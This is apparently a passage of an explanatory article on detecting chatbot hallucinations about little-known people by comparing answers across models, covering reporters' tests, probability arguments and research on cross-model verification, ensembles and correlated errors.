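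| Question about | Chatbot | Answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor Al-Sibai | Gemini | Ahmad Durak Sibai, the name of a Syrian painter born in 1935 | Not married |
| Rax King, an author | ChatGPT | "Levon Honkers" | Married to someone else |
| Rax King, who asked for herself | Gemini | Single | Married |
| Kevin Okemwa | ChatGPT | No information about his marital status | Not stated |
| Kevin Okemwa | Copilot | Much the same, mixed with details of his namesakes | Not stated |

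Claude generally declined to name anyone, and Gemini and ChatGPT sometimes declined too. Neither reporter says how many questions were asked, and reporters are more likely to publish strange answers than dull ones, so the test doesn't provide an error rate.

We can see where some of the wrong names came from. King had put "Levon Honkers" in her social media display name as a joke. The painter shares part of Al-Sibai's surname, and another Futurism writer, Frank Landymore, was said to be married to an Austrian composer called Landymore.

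ChatGPT repeatedly named Levon Honkers under several wordings of the question, and its third answer included the detail that he had recently turned 44. A self-consistency check would have accepted this name. A cross-model check, which compares answers from two or more models, would have raised doubts about it, since Gemini's answer was that King was single. But Gemini was also wrong, so the comparison would have exposed an error without supplying the right name.

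Gemini had also given a different answer to Al-Sibai's question about King, with a true statement about a former spouse and a false one involving the columnist Danny Lavery. Comparing a single answer from each of two chatbots therefore mixes differences between the models with variation in each model's own answers. Asking each chatbot more than once helps to separate the two.

### What agreement and disagreement imply

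If a question has one right answer, at least one of two incompatible answers is wrong, and both may be. A birthday is a clearer example than a spouse because it never changes.

Suppose two models each know or guess Edda Marwick's birthday correctly 20% of the time. Suppose also that their answers are independent and that each model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other 364 dates. Four things can happen:

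| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4.0% |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 32.0% |
| Both wrong, different dates | 0.8 × 0.8 × 363/364 | 63.8% |
| Both wrong, same date | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/364 | 0.2% |

The models disagree about 96% of the time, and in 67% of those cases neither is right. Someone who then picks one of the two dates at random has only a 17% chance of being right, slightly worse than before the check. When the models agree, however, they are right about 96% of the time. In general, if each model is right with probability $q$ and there are $k$ equally likely wrong answers,

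$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2/k}$$

Agreement is such good evidence here because two independent guessers rarely hit on the same wrong date. That changes if they can copy a mistake from the same place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both models repeat one wrong source, such as a web page with the wrong birthday, and that otherwise they behave as before. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.04}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0418} \approx 0.26$$

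The figure falls from 96% to 26% because most of the agreement now comes from the shared mistake. If the shared source were right nine times out of ten, the figure would be 92%. So how strongly agreement supports an answer depends heavily on how reliable the shared source is, which a reader usually can't see.

When the models disagree, both are wrong in 67% of cases, with or without the shared source, because two models that copy the same page never contradict each other. Disagreement is therefore a more robust signal than agreement, although it shows only that at least one answer is wrong.

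### When a second model is worth calling

*LM vs LM* (2023) borrows the idea of cross-examination from the courtroom to find errors. One model, the examiner, questions another over several turns about a claim it has made and looks for contradictions. If the claim is that Marwick trained in Leeds, the examiner might ask when she moved there and who taught her. The examiner doesn't need to know anything about her, because all the information comes from the model being questioned. This is a self-consistency check with a better questioner, so a false but consistent biography could pass it.

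*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that repeating a question misses two kinds of error, one tied to the question and the other to the model. Its method rephrases the question without changing its meaning and compares the answers with another model's. Rephrasing alone wouldn't have caught "Levon Honkers", an answer that stayed the same through several changes of wording. A second model would probably have given a different answer, unless it had picked up the same display name.

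In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how much a second model helps to detect false answers. They first estimated how well this can be done by repeating questions to one model. They drew ten answers to each question from the model and had software score how strongly each answer implied each of the others. They then trained a small network to predict, from these scores alone, whether the model's main answer was false. The best existing self-consistency methods did almost as well as this network, which suggests that better ways of comparing one model's answers would help little.

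Next they drew ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and scored the disagreement within the target and between the two models:

$$D_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} e(a_j, a_k) \qquad D_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} e(a_j, b_k)$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers from each model, the $a$'s are the target's answers and the $b$'s are the verifier's. The score $e$ is near 1 if the first answer implies the second and near 0 if it doesn't.

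One of their examples asks who first sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The target, Llama 3 70B, named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea once. The verifier, Mixtral, correctly named Rea all ten times. If $e$ were exactly 0 or 1, 18 of the 100 pairs within the target and 90 of the 100 pairs across the two models would disagree. The published scores are close to these proportions, at 0.183 and 0.922. The wrong answer looked fairly safe when the target's answers were compared only with each other, but very doubtful when they were compared with Mixtral's.

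Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairings of five open models on three sets of general knowledge questions. They measured detection of false answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Adding a second model, Llama 3 70B, as the verifier raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the question set.

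A weaker verifier could also help, up to a point. When Llama 2 13B checked the much stronger Llama 3 70B, detection improved as the weaker model checked more of the questions, then got worse. The weaker model presumably answered some questions correctly that the stronger one got wrong, but its mistakes began to make right answers look doubtful.

Because a verifier costs money to run, Xue and colleagues use it selectively:

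1. If the target's answers barely disagree, accept the answer.
2. If they disagree a lot, reject it.
3. If they fall in between, call the verifier and decide by how far the two models disagree.

Calling the strong verifier on 40% to 49% of questions gave 70% of the possible improvement. Getting 95% required calling it on 72% to 87% of questions.

This rule saves money by skipping a check that someone verifying a biography may want. If a model gives the same false answer every time, its disagreement score is close to 0, so the system accepts the answer without consulting the verifier. Repeating the question can't reveal that kind of error, but a second model might. For a person with a single question about Marwick, asking a second chatbot takes perhaps a minute, so it makes sense to do so even when the first seems certain.

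### Pooling the answers of a team

Researchers can also ask more than two models and take the most common answer. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) did this with teams of open models in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*. They also calculated the semantic entropy of the pooled answers, a measure of disagreement that Farquhar and colleagues had applied to a single model.

Suppose four models each answer ten times where Marwick was born. Two always answer York, one always answers Leeds and one always answers Hull. Each model looks perfectly certain by itself, because its answers have an entropy of 0. The pooled answers are half York, a quarter Leeds and a quarter Hull, and their entropy of 1.04 is a clear warning of error. But York is wrong and still wins the vote, so pooling the models detects the error without correcting it.

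Till and colleagues drew their teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, on subjects such as mathematics, science and common misconceptions. They compared each team with its own members, always using about 40 answers per question in total. The table shows the average percentage change for 586 teams whose members were all fairly strong and similar in ability.

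| Team compared with | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC | Teams with higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best member | +1.3% | +1.8% | 92% |
| Its median member | +3.7% | +5.6% | 99% |
| Its worst member | +9.7% | +18.8% | 100% |

A team of models is useful mostly because the user doesn't have to know which model is best, so someone who already knows gains little. The gain also depends on which models are in the team. When Till and colleagues chose models for similar, but not necessarily high, ability, only 68% of the teams beat their best member at detecting errors.

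The method has a weakness that matters for obscure people. As Till and colleagues acknowledge, several models that share a false answer can outvote the only one that is right about a niche subject. In the York example, only one model correctly answered that Marwick came from Hull. Her birthday would be less of a problem, because a correct minority can win when the other models have no common guess. If three models scattered 30 guesses across the calendar and the fourth gave the true date ten times, the true date would easily win.

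### Mistakes that models share

All these methods work best when different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

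| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after accounting for other features such as accuracy. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Asking a rival company's chatbot for a second opinion therefore reduces shared errors only a little, and two highly accurate chatbots may share more of their errors than two less accurate ones.

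A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model either. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Asking one chatbot to grade another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used each company's strongest model as a judge, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If two chatbots would both wrongly answer that Marwick comes from York, the second will mark the first one's answer as correct.

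Random choice is a low standard of comparison, though. People who write exams make some wrong options tempting, and a tempting option attracts models that have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated from the other 36 how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. They then calculated

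$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement on errors} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means that a pair shares no more errors than the questions and the two models' error rates would explain.

Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which pairs would share errors on ten tests, using only how the models write. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two replies compress together:

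$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

$C(x)$ is the size of reply $x$ after compression, and $C(xy)$ is the size of both replies compressed as one file. If each reply shrinks to 1,000 bytes and the pair to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Two replies built from the same patterns would have a smaller distance, since the compressor could reuse patterns from the first reply to compress the second. The researchers then removed the part of this distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

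Pairs with a larger distance shared fewer errors on all ten tests. The link was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. Average $\kappa$ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different ones, which still shared more mistakes than expected.

Differences in meaning predicted almost nothing by themselves, with $\kappa$ at 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant. Two chatbots that give different opinions on open questions may still make the same factual errors. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a more distant pair catches more of these errors.

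Two models can also make the same error confidently. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about 5 would have been expected. Both models usually repeated that wrong option across attempts.

### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors affect a vote. It tested 15 models, without web search, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to much weaker ones.

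| Method | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| At least one of the 15 right | 98.4% |

For all but five questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, and it would almost automatically be high for any question that only one or two models missed.

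In Manrique and colleagues' study, majority voting did better than 11 of the 15 models, so a user who had picked one of them at random would probably have gained from it. Their conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore more negative than their results. The result fits Till and colleagues' finding that pooling mainly protects against choosing a poor model. Pooling did worse against the best model here than in Till and colleagues' study, perhaps because weak models' votes counted as much as strong ones'.

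The two studies are harder to reconcile on strong models. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, while Till and colleagues found that teams of models gained more from pooling as their members got stronger. Till and colleagues suggest that both can be true, because a stronger model may repeat its own false answers more consistently. Asking it again would then catch fewer of them, leaving more for other models to catch. The largest model in their teams had 141 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gain persists among today's leading chatbots.

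### From exam questions to people

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which make accidental agreement far more common than it would be for many questions about people. Two models that both guess wrongly have a 1 in 3 chance of matching when there are four options, but only a 1 in 364 chance when the question is a birthday. If two independent models are each right half the time, the formula above shows that their agreement is correct 75% of the time with four options and 99.7% of the time with birthdays.

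The rates of shared error on the leaderboards therefore don't carry over to birthdays. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they named the same wrong birthday that often, then in the example where each model is right 20% of the time, a date they agreed on would be right only 9% of the time, compared with 96% if they guessed independently. None of these studies measures where real questions about obscure people fall between those two figures.

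Agreement between two models means less when a question has few possible answers or one obvious guess, because both may arrive at the same answer without a common source. The same is true of agreement when one model is asked repeatedly.

Shared sources raise the risk again. Kandpal and colleagues found that large collections of training text tend to cover the same facts. These collections may well share some errors too. Web search can make two models' answers even more alike. If both had read Wikipedia while it still listed a false wife for Fintan O'Toole, both could have repeated her name. Two search systems that find the same pages about two people with the same name could also make the same mistake of treating them as one person.

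Readers can check a claim about a famous person against many pages, but Marwick may have only her workshop's website. If three chatbots all cite that site for the year the workshop opened, the reader has three copies of one statement. It may well be true, because she is in a good position to know, but the second and third chatbots add no evidence. Comparing the links quickly reveals this, though it won't reveal a source that the models share through their training. Turning search off stops the chatbots from looking up the same page, but for someone this obscure it will often leave only guesses and refusals.

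### Objections with and without evidence

A reader who suspects that an agreed answer is wrong can challenge it. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests what kind of challenge works. Its system generates eight answers to a multiple-choice medical question and, if they differ, searches for evidence and tries again. All eight answers come from the same model, so the experiment tests one model's agreement with itself. The researchers repeated it with three different small models but never combined answers from different models.

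On the MedQA test, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Comparing the explanations behind the eight answers helped only slightly. On MedQA, agreement among the explanations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance.

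The researchers then had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, used them to retrieve documents, and drew eight new answers. They counted the original answer as overturned if it no longer had a majority. Across three tests, this process overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

Further trials on MedQA showed that the documents were responsible:

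- An instruction to play devil's advocate, without any documents, overturned none of the 746 answers.
- Irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong answers.
- Real counter-evidence with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones.

The last pair of figures makes the challenge look more useful than it was, because right answers were much more common than wrong ones. The challenge overturned 12 of the 100 wrong answers and about 23 of the 646 right ones, so only about a third of the overturned answers had been wrong. Counter-evidence identifies some answers that deserve a closer look, but surviving it is very weak evidence that an answer is right, since about 12% of the surviving answers were wrong, compared with 13% of all answers before the challenge.

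Models also differ in how easily they can be made to change their answers. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 54.2% of its wrong answers, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

In medicine, the system has a large literature to search for objections. For Marwick, it might find no document that mentions her birthplace, and it would keep "York" only because nothing contradicted it. The pattern has not been tested with several different models or on open questions. But the experiment suggests that giving a chatbot a document is more useful than telling it to think again.

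### Which record would settle it

Refusals are easy to misread in a comparison. If one chatbot names a husband for Marwick and another declines to answer, the refusal neither contradicts nor supports the first chatbot's answer.

Details that a chatbot seems to have invented may also be true of another person with the same name. ChatGPT declined to name a spouse for Joe Wilkins, a Futurism contributor, but described him as a professor with a memoir, several poetry collections and two children. Al-Sibai treats this as a fake biography, but it could be an accurate description of another Joe Wilkins. If a second chatbot described the journalist, that wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had invented the details or described someone else.

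A record made independently of the chatbots can settle such cases. A university's thesis catalogue, for example, could provide the real title of Kalai's dissertation, which comparing three invented titles could not. The record has to identify the person by more than a name, such as by date of birth or address, or it may repeat the confusion between people who share that name. Private people's records are often closed to strangers, and then the only reliable options may be to ask the person or leave the question open.

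| Two chatbots' answers | What a reader may conclude | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| They agree: both give the same birthday for Marwick | Probably right if they reached it independently. If both relied on one page, only as reliable as that page. | A birth certificate, or Marwick herself |
| They contradict each other: each names a different husband | At least one is wrong if both mean the same woman at the same date. Both may be, and she may be unmarried. | A marriage certificate, plus any later record of divorce or death |
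| One declines: "a piano tuner from Hull" and "I have no information" | The refusal neither confirms nor refutes the answer. | A trade association's membership list, or the workshop itself |
| They describe different people: a piano tuner and a marathon runner | Both may be right. The question needs a place, occupation or age. | Records that link each name to a second detail, such as a business address or a running club |
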